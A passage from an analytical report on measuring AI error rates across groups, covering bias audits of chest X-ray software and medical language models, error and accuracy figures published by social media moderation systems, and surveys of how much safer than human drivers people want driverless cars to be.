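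Only the collection from a Boston hospital recorded race and insurance. There, the software missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It often missed disease even more in patients who were in two of these groups. In a collection from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the software missed disease most often in men and in people over 80. But the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and the test included very few people over 80.

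A common explanation for such gaps is that software learns less about groups with few examples. This may be true of Hispanic patients, who made up 6% of the Boston images, and of people under 20, who made up 2%, but it can't explain the result for women, who made up 48%. Software may also learn to predict good health more often in groups that are usually healthy. The results fit this explanation, because the groups whose illnesses the software missed more often also had fewer false alarms.

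The labels may also be biased. Another program had extracted them from doctors' reports, so if doctors had overlooked disease more often in Black patients, the audit would have counted the patients with missed disease as healthy. The audit also couldn't compare the software with doctors, because the doctors' reports defined the right answers.

Whether a group is worse off can also depend on which error rate the auditor uses. When the software called someone healthy, it was more likely to be right about women than men, and about younger people than older ones. In an invented example, half of the older patients and a fifth of the younger ones are ill. The software misses 20% of the sick older patients and 30% of the sick younger ones, and gives false alarms for 20% of the healthy older patients and 10% of the healthy younger ones. The miss rate is higher for younger patients, but among the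 people the software calls healthy, 8% of the younger ones are ill, compared with 20% of the older ones. If groups differ in how often they are ill, no imperfect software can give them equal miss rates, equal false alarm rates and equally reliable "healthy" results all at once.

### Subsets that nobody labeled

An audit can compare only groups that someone has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how an average can hide worse results for a medically distinct set of patients. Software for detecting a collapsed lung was scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The software scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who didn't.

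The software was better at detecting collapsed lungs in patients who already had a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, than in untreated patients, who were still in danger. It had probably learned to recognize the drain. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had one, so the overall score mostly reflected its performance on the patients who needed it least.

A separate program for hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 that were one type of break through the neck of the thighbone. That type made up an eighth of the fractures but more than half of the dozen or so that the program missed.

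Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe several ways to find such subsets. Experts can label subtypes in advance, but only the ones they think of. A radiologist can look through the errors for a pattern, which is how the problem with drains was found. Software can also sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. This worked for drains, which appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung images in the higher-error cluster and 84% in the lower-error one, but it didn't help much with X-rays of bones. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) says that failures still don't always match the categories developers have on record.

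Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that human experts work hard to learn to spot rare and dangerous cases. Radiologists might therefore have had a smaller performance gap between patients with and without drains, but the study didn't test radiologists on the same images.

### Radiologists and AI on the same X-rays

To judge whether software makes a group worse off, an auditor needs both the software's and the doctors' error rates for that group. Suppose doctors miss disease in 20% of sick men and 30% of sick women. Software that misses 8% of the men and 22% of the women widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 14, but both groups are better off. Software that misses 30% of each group closes the gap by making men worse off.

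Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared software and doctors directly. They mainly tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with doctors' written reports instead of from labeled diagnoses. On 666 X-rays from Stanford that three radiologists had also read, the software did as well as the radiologists or better on the three conditions the study highlights, but its gaps in missed disease by sex, age and race were larger than theirs. The difference was especially large between Black women and white men.

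This is good evidence that software can match doctors on average and still treat groups less equally. The size of the difference is less certain. About 5% of the full Stanford collection shows Black patients, so at that rate only about 36 of the 666 images would, and fewer still would show Black patients with any one condition. The study reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which a sample of this size can't support. They probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as new data. Radiologists also set the correct answers for the test, so mistakes they tend to share would not have counted against the three radiologists being tested.

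The study mainly compares gaps, so it doesn't settle whether Black women would be better off with the software or with the radiologists, though a larger test could. If about a quarter of cases are missed, detecting a five-point change in the gap would take roughly 2,350 sick patients in each group, or fewer if the software and the doctors tended to miss the same people.

Newer training methods haven't removed the gaps. Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero on Spanish X-rays, where the gap between women and men exceeded five points for 31 of 48 findings. CheXzero had smaller gaps than an older type of model trained on labeled diagnoses on images from the Boston hospital whose X-rays it had learned from, but generally larger gaps on images from elsewhere. It could infer patients' race from an X-ray much better than radiologists, who did barely better than guessing. It may use race as a shortcut,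 but the study doesn't prove this.

For skin conditions, even measuring the gap is hard. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the usual scale for skin tone was not designed for that purpose and that researchers have questioned how consistently people apply it.

In practice, a radiologist would usually read the X-ray with the software's help, and might correct the software's bias or adopt it. The MASAI trial had the right design to test which happens, but it had no data on race.

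### Language models

Auditors usually test language models by changing a detail about the patient and leaving the rest of the case the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models written cases of people in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the name, and compared each answer with the answer for a white man. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and every difference in rated pain severity was within one point on a ten-point scale.

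The results for opioids are less certain. In a smaller study of four models, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, and they could have missed a gap of that size in a model. They didn't give their cases to doctors, so they can't say whether the models would narrow the human gap.

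The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patients got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers. A hospital that switched models could change everyone's treatment without changing the gap between groups.

Racial and sex gaps in pain treatment seem to have shrunk as models have improved. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently on cases from one collection, but an audit of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases from the same collection found no effect of race or sex. In other areas of medicine, the evidence is mixed. Young and Matthews describe a test of 12 models on medical questions, in which accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 points, and an audit of emergency triage, where the model decides how urgently to treat someone. In the triage audit, mentioning race, language or insurance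 did not lead to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning a psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use did, which an audit of only race and sex would have missed.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found bias more often by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance than by education. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that three models changed the urgency they assigned to identical symptoms according to the patient's economic status, but in a direction it describes as protective. It attributes this to the models' assumptions about access to care. The effect persisted when the models were told to avoid bias, and their stated reasoning mostly didn't mention it.

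A model may also, by chance, answer the same question differently when asked twice. In one study cited by Young and Matthews, a medical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeat pairs. Auditors need to measure this random variation first, or they will mistake it for bias.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested whether models raised or lowered a case's urgency when demographic details were changed. GPT-OSS-120B lowered it in 12.9% of cases and raised it in 13.4%, an even split that could easily be random. MedGemma-27B-IT lowered it in 23.2% and raised it in only 6.2%, which is harder to explain by chance. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training kept the same urgency in 96.5% of cases.

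### Ways to close a gap

The table shows an invented example in which software misses disease twice as often in group B as in group A.

| | A: sick people missed | A: false alarms | B: sick people missed | B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Discard one in nine of A's warnings at random | 20% | 9% | 20% | 10% |
| Use a lower cut-off for B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
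| Improve the software for B | 10% | 10% | 13% | 10% |

Discarding A's warnings is an example of levelling down, which makes the groups equal by treating one of them worse. For every 1,000 sick people in A, the software misses 100 more, and nobody in B benefits. A hospital is unlikely to do this knowingly, but a developer who aimed only for equal error rates could end up doing something similar.

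Using separate cut-offs helps the sick people in B, but 150 more of every 1,000 healthy people there get a false alarm. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the follow-up. A second look at an X-ray is a small burden on a patient, but a biopsy is a much larger one.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues have other objections to separate cut-offs. The hospital has to know each patient's group, and people don't always describe their race consistently. Small groups provide too little data to set a cut-off accurately. The number of cut-offs also grows quickly, since two sexes, five age bands and five racial groups would require 50. If the software is less accurate for one group, changing the cut-offs may not equalize both kinds of error without deliberately making the software worse for the other group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that this is ethical, although they think miss rates should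 be equal even where a disease is rarer in one group.

Improving the software for the worst-off group is the best of these options when it is possible. Some training methods minimize the error of the worst-performing group, but the standard version requires the groups to be identified in advance, so it doesn't help with an unlabeled subset. Simpler fixes have had mixed results. When Yang and colleagues included the patient's demographic details in the question, CheXzero's gaps between groups shrank for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

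Correcting the target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, may be the most promising approach where the target is the problem. In a program with a fixed number of places, admitting some people means turning others away. But the people who lost their places would have been healthier than those who gained them, so this is very different from levelling down.

A requirement for equal error rates is probably most useful as a warning sign. A developer whose software fails it has reason to check for bad labels or missing data, but shouldn't be able to pass by making the software worse for the group it serves best.

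### What regulators ask for and what companies publish

By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized about 1,450 medical devices that use AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most were authorized as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. None appears to use generative AI. The law also exempts some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. Many uses of language models may therefore never go through FDA review.

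The FDA's principles for machine learning include using representative data and considering how well a device works for subgroups. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which includes an example of a "model card", a short standard summary of a device. The draft is nonbinding, and an FDA planning list includes it among the documents still to be finalized.

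Few companies have published much about particular patient groups. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 4.5% reported their study participants' demographics, and 8.7% reported an assessment of bias. Reporting may have improved since. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 43.5% of the 168 public summaries for devices authorized in 2024 gave patients' sex and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. But those figures don't show how well the devices worked for each group. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of about 20 approved products gave results by age, sex or ethnicity.

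Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that the FDA may have seen results by group that don't appear in the public summary. This is a fair point about the FDA, but it doesn't help a hospital choosing between products.

Published studies of radiology AI usually lack the data needed to compare results across patient groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of products on the market. Only 77 gave both the size of each group and the product's results for it, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Reporting was not clearly better in newer studies, and it was no worse in studies paid for by the manufacturer.

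Without results by group, a good average allows for a very poor result in one of them. Walston and colleagues use this formula for the lowest possible sensitivity in a group:

lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share of patients

The formula assumes that the group makes up the same share of sick patients as of all patients. Across the collected studies of one widely tested chest X-ray product, overall sensitivity averaged 84% and women made up 47% of patients. Sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66% if the software found every sick man. For a group that made up 14% of patients, sensitivity could be zero.

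These are extreme cases, and the real gaps are probably much smaller. But results published by group would not always be precise enough to show that the gaps are smaller. Walston and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the patients in a study have tuberculosis, measuring sensitivity to within about five percentage points for each sex takes roughly 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they checked, 14 may have been too small to compare the sexes.

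## Error rates in automated content moderation

Large social media platforms regularly publish error figures for their moderation, but these don't show how particular groups of users fare. Makers of medical AI rarely publish results by patient group either. Moderation software decides whether posts, videos and accounts break a platform's rules. When it removes a harmless post (a false positive), the author loses out. When it leaves an abusive post up (a false negative), the post's targets remain exposed. The two errors therefore usually hurt different people, whereas the same patient can suffer from both a missed disease and a false alarm.

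### What platforms publish

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes four kinds of figure that people often quote as evidence of safety.

The first measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at 0.07% to 0.08% for nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence comes closest to measuring residual harm, but it averages over all viewers. Suppose that 0.05% of all views are of hateful posts, and that a minority group accounts for 2% of all views. If 1% of that group's views are of hateful posts, the figure for everyone else is about 0.03%, and the average does not show this difference.

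The proactive rate is the share of removed content that the platform found before anyone reported it. It leaves out everything that nobody caught, and it can rise when users stop reporting. If software finds 900 hateful posts and users report another 100, the proactive rate is 90%. If the people under attack lose patience and report only 50, the rate rises to about 95%, although 50 more hateful posts stay up.

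Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that, to measure it, people check samples of removed content against the company's rules. In the first half of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports mistaken removals as a share of everything people post, which was less than 0.1%. Both figures can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of posts and gets about one removal in ten wrong.

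An overall precision figure mostly reflects the most common violations. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025. Spam made up 46% of them and hateful conduct 4%. If half of the hateful-conduct removals had been wrong and 93% of all other removals had been right, overall precision would still have been about 91%. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Meta estimates wrong removals separately for each policy area before adding them up, but the method does not break them down by who wrote the posts.

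The last kind of figure is how many decisions users appeal and how many the platform reverses. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions, and the European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. The 30% isn't an error rate, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. If a platform got 99% of 100,000 decisions right, and users appealed 10% of the wrong ones but only 0.1% of the right ones, about half of the appeals would succeed. A group whose members don't know how to appeal, or don't expect to win, would hardly appear in the figures.

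### A million posts

In an invented example, 1% of a million posts break the rules. The software catches 90% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless posts. It removes 9,000 posts correctly and 9,900 wrongly, because harmless posts outnumber rule-breaking ones 99 to 1. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 98.9%, slightly below the 99% that software would score by removing nothing.

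Suppose that speakers of one dialect write 10% of the posts. The software wrongly removes 3% of their harmless posts and 0.78% of everyone else's, so the overall rate of wrongful removal is still about 1%. The table is based on the assumptions that 1% of each group's posts break the rules and that the software catches 90% of them.

| | Dialect group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 99,000 | 891,000 | 990,000 |
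| Wrongly removed | 2,970 (3%) | 6,950 (0.78%) | 9,920 (1%) |
| Rightly removed | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 77% | 46% | 52% |

The dialect group writes 10% of the posts but has 30% of the wrong removals. Its harmless posts are nearly four times as likely to be removed as those of other users. The group could still be better off than before if human moderators used to remove 4% of its harmless posts.

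Meta's published error rate is much lower than 1%, but its errors could follow the same pattern. If Meta wrongly removed 900 of every million posts, and the dialect group wrote 10% of all posts but 30% of those wrongly removed, its speakers would lose 0.27% of their posts and everyone else 0.07%.

### Claims that AI moderates better than people

Meta has made the most specific claims. In 2025 it wrote that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. That December it reported that, in one test, language models had detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than its existing software and reviewers. Meta (2026) announced in March that newer systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, while making over 60% fewer mistakes, and had found 5,000 scam attempts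 a day that none of those teams had caught.

The 60% figure probably overstates the benefit to people whose posts Meta wrongly removes. If "rate of mistakes" means the share of removals that are wrong, the larger number of removals partly offsets the lower rate. For example, if reviewers make 900 right removals and 100 wrong ones, their mistake rate is 10%. Software that makes 1,800 right removals with a mistake rate of 4% makes 75 wrong ones, which is only 25% fewer. This is still a good result, since the software also catches twice as many violating posts.

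Dialect also matters relatively little in the examples Meta chose, such as fake celebrity accounts. It matters more in deciding whether a word is a slur or a greeting, which can depend on who is speaking.

The Financial Times reported the broadest claim in June 2026. According to heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models made 13% fewer errors than people on average in Meta's internal tests and found 10% more violations. Language models already handled about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and Meta expected that share to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

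Total errors can fall by 13% while one group's errors rise. By the earlier arithmetic on shares of harm, a 13% reduction rules out an increase only for a group that used to suffer more than 87% of the errors. If the dialect group suffered 30% of the errors under human moderators and 45% under the software, its errors would have risen by about 30% (0.87 × 45 ÷ 30), and Meta's claim would still be true.

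The choice of human reviewers for comparison also matters. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing each system with the company's most experienced reviewers, which is a demanding test. But Meta's standard for deploying a system is that it consistently does better than "current methods", which include older software and contractors. Meta lists fairness among the things it evaluates but gives no results by group.

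Some employees doubt the figures. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports an insider's complaint that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that the rapid rollout has too little oversight. Meta rejects the criticism. It has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so the test results may partly reflect a model that Meta is replacing.

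TikTok's claims are about software alone. Social Media Today reports that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and that TikTok confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions as correct. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them automatically. If 2.4% of those automated removals were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed over two million uploads in six months.

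### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results, for the second half of 2025. In the table, recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the software caught.

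The three figures together imply something the platforms didn't state, which is how much of the content they tested broke the rules:

share breaking the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The last column applies this formula to each platform.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
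| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

The platforms seem to have measured different things. YouTube's figures seem to be for ordinary uploads, of which about 1% break the rules. Per million items, the software would catch about 16 of 10,800 violations and wrongly flag about three harmless items. Its accuracy would be almost the same as that of the invented software above, which catches 9,000 violations. This is unlikely to describe all of YouTube's automated moderation, so the recall figure probably has a narrower meaning.

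TikTok's figures only make sense if nearly everything in its test broke the rules, as would happen if TikTok sampled videos its systems had already flagged. High accuracy on such a sample is weak evidence about how often the software removes ordinary harmless videos. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set of decisions, since its precision and recall would give an accuracy of at least 89%. They may be averages over countries or systems, and other platforms' figures may be too, which would make the last column only approximate.

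TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Half a year later the figure was 91.8%, and a change of definition may also explain why it fell so far.

The law requires platforms to report these indicators for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which is the closest they must come to publishing results by group. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The requirement doesn't cover Arabic, Turkish or Russian, which millions of people in Europe write in. A single figure for English or French also combines all dialects of the language.

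The EU's public database of moderation decisions can't fill the gap. The eight platforms sent it 630 million entries for those six months, but an entry can't be linked to a post or its author. Researchers also can't rely on it to compare software with people. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, even though it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although they report using automation heavily.

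### Audits by dialect and language

To learn how moderation treats a particular group, researchers have had to test the software themselves or get access to a company. The best-known test is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, which Sap, Card and colleagues published in 2019. They found that in several widely used collections of tweets, human labelers had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Software trained on these labels showed the same bias. In one collection, it wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users.

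These classifiers are much older than the language models platforms now use, and the researchers inferred dialect with another program. The study still matters because it traced the bias to the human labelers, who were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English.

Such results can easily mislead. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites a statistic about Facebook's software for detecting terrorist content, from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. Press reports in 2021 said that the software wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. It can't plausibly have deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. More likely, 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent. In the invented example, the dialect group has the same share of wrong removals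 with a false-positive rate of only 3%. The figure is bad either way, but at that rate the two readings would differ by a factor of more than 20 in how often nonviolent Arabic posts are deleted.

Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. In its report, published in September 2022, BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content, measured per user, and left up too much violating content in Hebrew. This was partly because Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and had sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. BSR concluded that the bias was unintentional. A single average over both languages could have looked acceptable, because too much removal in one would have offset too little in the other.

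BSR also found that wrongly removed posts had left some Palestinian users with strikes on their accounts, which reduced how many people saw their later posts. Penalties that build up can turn a modest gap into a large one. Suppose everyone posts 1,000 times a year, the dialect group loses 0.27% of its posts wrongly and everyone else 0.07%, and a platform suspends anyone with five wrong removals in a year. If the mistakes are independent, about 14% of the dialect group would be suspended, compared with 0.08% of everyone else, so a fourfold gap in wrong removals would become a gap of about 170-fold in suspensions.

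Users also struggle to get wrongful suspensions reviewed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's software has been deleting accounts by mistake and that users can often appeal only to more AI. Meta says people make the final decision on these appeals. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the Digital Services Act, describes over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. By the end of March 2026, platforms had supplied the content needed to review fewer than 150 of them.

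### Tests of newer moderators

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI and Amazon, using five million queries. The services often treated words for identity groups, such as "black", as signs of hate. They too often flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQIA+ people.

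Both kinds of error can therefore harm the same groups. The software may remove a gay user's joke about himself but leave up a coded attack on him. Adjusting the cut-off would reduce one error only by increasing the other, so the software has to get better at telling such jokes from attacks.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, also 2025) compared seven systems, most of them language models, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often disagreed about the same sentence, and they disagreed more about groups defined by education, class or interests than about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. A platform that switched models, as Meta is doing, could therefore change which groups it protects without changing its rules.

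Dialect has had less attention. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, late 2024) tested three language models on toxic text in 60 varieties from ten groups of related languages. The models' ratings shifted with the dialect, but they matched human ratings even less closely than they matched each other across dialects.

These tests used artificial sentences or existing collections of posts, and did not compare the models with a platform's human moderators. Newer models may also have smaller gaps between groups, as seems to have happened with race and sex in pain treatment.

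### Abuse that stays up

A good average can hide missed abuse just as it can hide wrong removals. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 rule-breaking posts in the hypothetical million attack one minority, often in coded language. The software catches 70% of those and 95% of the others, so it still catches 90% overall. It misses 600 posts attacking the minority and 400 others, so attacks on the minority make up a fifth of the rule-breaking posts but three-fifths of those missed.

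Appeals Centre Europe gives some evidence that platforms miss abuse. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, including attacks on Roma people, migrants and religious minorities, and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. It also reviewed 77 removals for hate speech and disagreed with 45%. People chose which disputes to bring, so neither percentage is an error rate, and the larger number of complaints about missed abuse could reflect organized campaigning by user groups. But reviewers applying the platform's own rules found hate speech in about a thousand of the posts left up, which is enough to show that platforms do miss it. Most reports don't say whether software or a person made the original decision.

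Missed abuse is also harder to count than wrong removals. Users usually find out when a platform removes their posts, but nobody is notified about posts it should have removed. To measure recall, a platform has to search ordinary content for violations its systems overlooked. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that the company plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring software misses the same coded abuse as the software that removes posts, that abuse won't be counted. Meta credits language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026, but part of that fall could come from the new way of measuring.

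### Labels that people dispute

The only way to score a content moderator is to ask other people to judge the same posts, and they disagree. No later event reveals whether a sarcastic post about immigrants was hateful. Errors in driving and cancer screening are easier to verify. A car crash is an observable event, and a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, which is why the MASAI trial could wait two years and count interval cancers.

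Measured prevalence can depend heavily on the reviewers who label the samples. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes this apparent rise of about half to better training for those reviewers.

Random mistakes by labelers make software look worse than it is. If labelers get 5% of cases wrong in each direction, a platform whose true precision is 95.6% will measure it as 91%, and about half of the software's apparent errors will be the labelers' errors.

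Bias that the labelers share with the software has the opposite effect. In the invented example, 77% of the removals in the dialect group were wrong, compared with 46% for everyone else. Suppose the labelers misread the dialect in the same way as the software and approve half of the group's wrong removals. The audit would then count only 38% of the group's removals as wrong, and the software would appear to treat the group better than other users.

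Adding labelers doesn't necessarily make labels more accurate. When Meta's two labelers disagree about a sample, a third breaks the tie, which gives the same result as a majority vote among three. Suppose one labeler in ten understands a dialect and the other nine always mistake a harmless phrase in it for abuse. A single labeler chosen at random would be right 10% of the time, but a majority of three would be right only about 3% of the time.

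Bias among labelers can affect both false negatives and false positives. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Software trained on their labels would learn to miss attacks on Black users and to wrongly remove those users' posts.

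These biases also affect the human baseline. Meta trained its language models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder, and it compares the models with its most experienced reviewers. A model would therefore be scored as accurate for copying a mistake those reviewers share, and could lose points for correcting it.

Precision and recall measure how well a platform follows its own rules, so a platform can improve both by changing its rules, without protecting anyone better. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, for example to allow claims that gay or transgender people are mentally ill. If a post making that claim stayed up, it counted as a false negative in 2024 but as a correct decision in 2025, although the people it targeted were just as exposed to it.

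Unlike with crashes, there is plenty of data. Detecting the gap between 3% and 0.78% would take about 600 harmless posts from each group, and the gap between 0.27% and 0.07% about 6,700. The difficult part is deciding which posts are harmless. An auditor could ask several readers who speak the dialect, along with members of the groups that the posts mention, and publish how often they disagreed as well as the majority's answer. If the platform's human moderators judged the same posts as the software, the audit would show whether speakers of the dialect were better off with the moderators or the software.

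## Surveys of how safe people want AI to be

An audit can show whether software makes fewer mistakes than people, but not how many fewer the public wants before accepting it. Researchers have tried to find out through surveys, and the best-known ones are about driverless cars.

### Four to five times as safe

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) estimated indirectly how much safer than human drivers people want driverless cars to be. They randomly assigned 499 people in China to judge risks from either human drivers or driverless cars. Each risk was expressed as a death rate, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and respondents rated it on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". Acceptance rose as the death rate fell. When the same share of each group accepted the risk, the death rate for human drivers was four to five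 times the rate for driverless cars.

A 2020 follow-up by Liu, Wang and Vincent, *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and added results for milder harms.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Times as safe, property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Times as safe, injuries | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Times as safe, deaths | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Yearly deaths per 100,000 people that half accept, human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
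| The same, driverless cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Actual road deaths per 100,000 people | 8.5 | 18.8 |

The researchers also proposed a stricter standard, a "broadly acceptable" risk, based on the level that half of respondents accept. To meet it, driverless cars would have to be about 38 times as safe as current traffic in South Korea and 376 times as safe in China. These figures are much weaker evidence than the ratio, because by the same test human driving would have to become eight times as safe in South Korea and 90 times as safe in China, yet people in both countries use the roads every day. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers. This probably affects the ratio less, because both groups faced the same difficulty.

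To check the ratio, they told 120 young Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. These participants rated the risk about as acceptable (4.61 on a ten-point scale) as another group had rated riding with an average human driver (4.62). Five times as safe therefore seems to be enough, but twice as safe, which nobody tested, might have been enough too.

By Waymo's figures, its cars already meet the level of safety people demand for injuries, since human drivers would have had 5.6 times as many injury crashes. Against the Insurance Institute's benchmark, the factor is only 1.9 to 2.7, depending on the city, which is below the Korean figure and close to the Chinese one.

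### People's opinion of their own driving

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. They asked half about a car that drove itself and half about a car with a human driver. Answers ranged from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that avoided 10% of accidents.

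The same people estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. Most drivers can in fact be safer than average. If one driver in ten caused half of all crashes, the other nine would have 44% fewer crashes than average.

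A second survey, of 896 people, avoided this problem by asking for a rank. The median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of American drivers, although no more than half of drivers can be in the safer half. The question was still muddled, because its example described a lower risk of dying while the answers were given as a rank.

People who think they drive very safely have a reason to refuse a car that is only slightly better than average. In the first survey, the odds of accepting a driverless car that avoided 75% of accidents were less than a quarter as high among people who rated their own driving above that level. But this link may not be causal. In a third study, of 1,925 people in May 2018, the researchers told half of the participants about the better-than-average effect. Those participants ranked their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and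 demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of driverless cars.

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 American adults, also suggests that people's opinion of their own driving explains little. In the poll, 72% said a car they drove themselves was safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 65% said the same of a car driven by an average person. Only 7% thought the driverless car was safer than the average person's.

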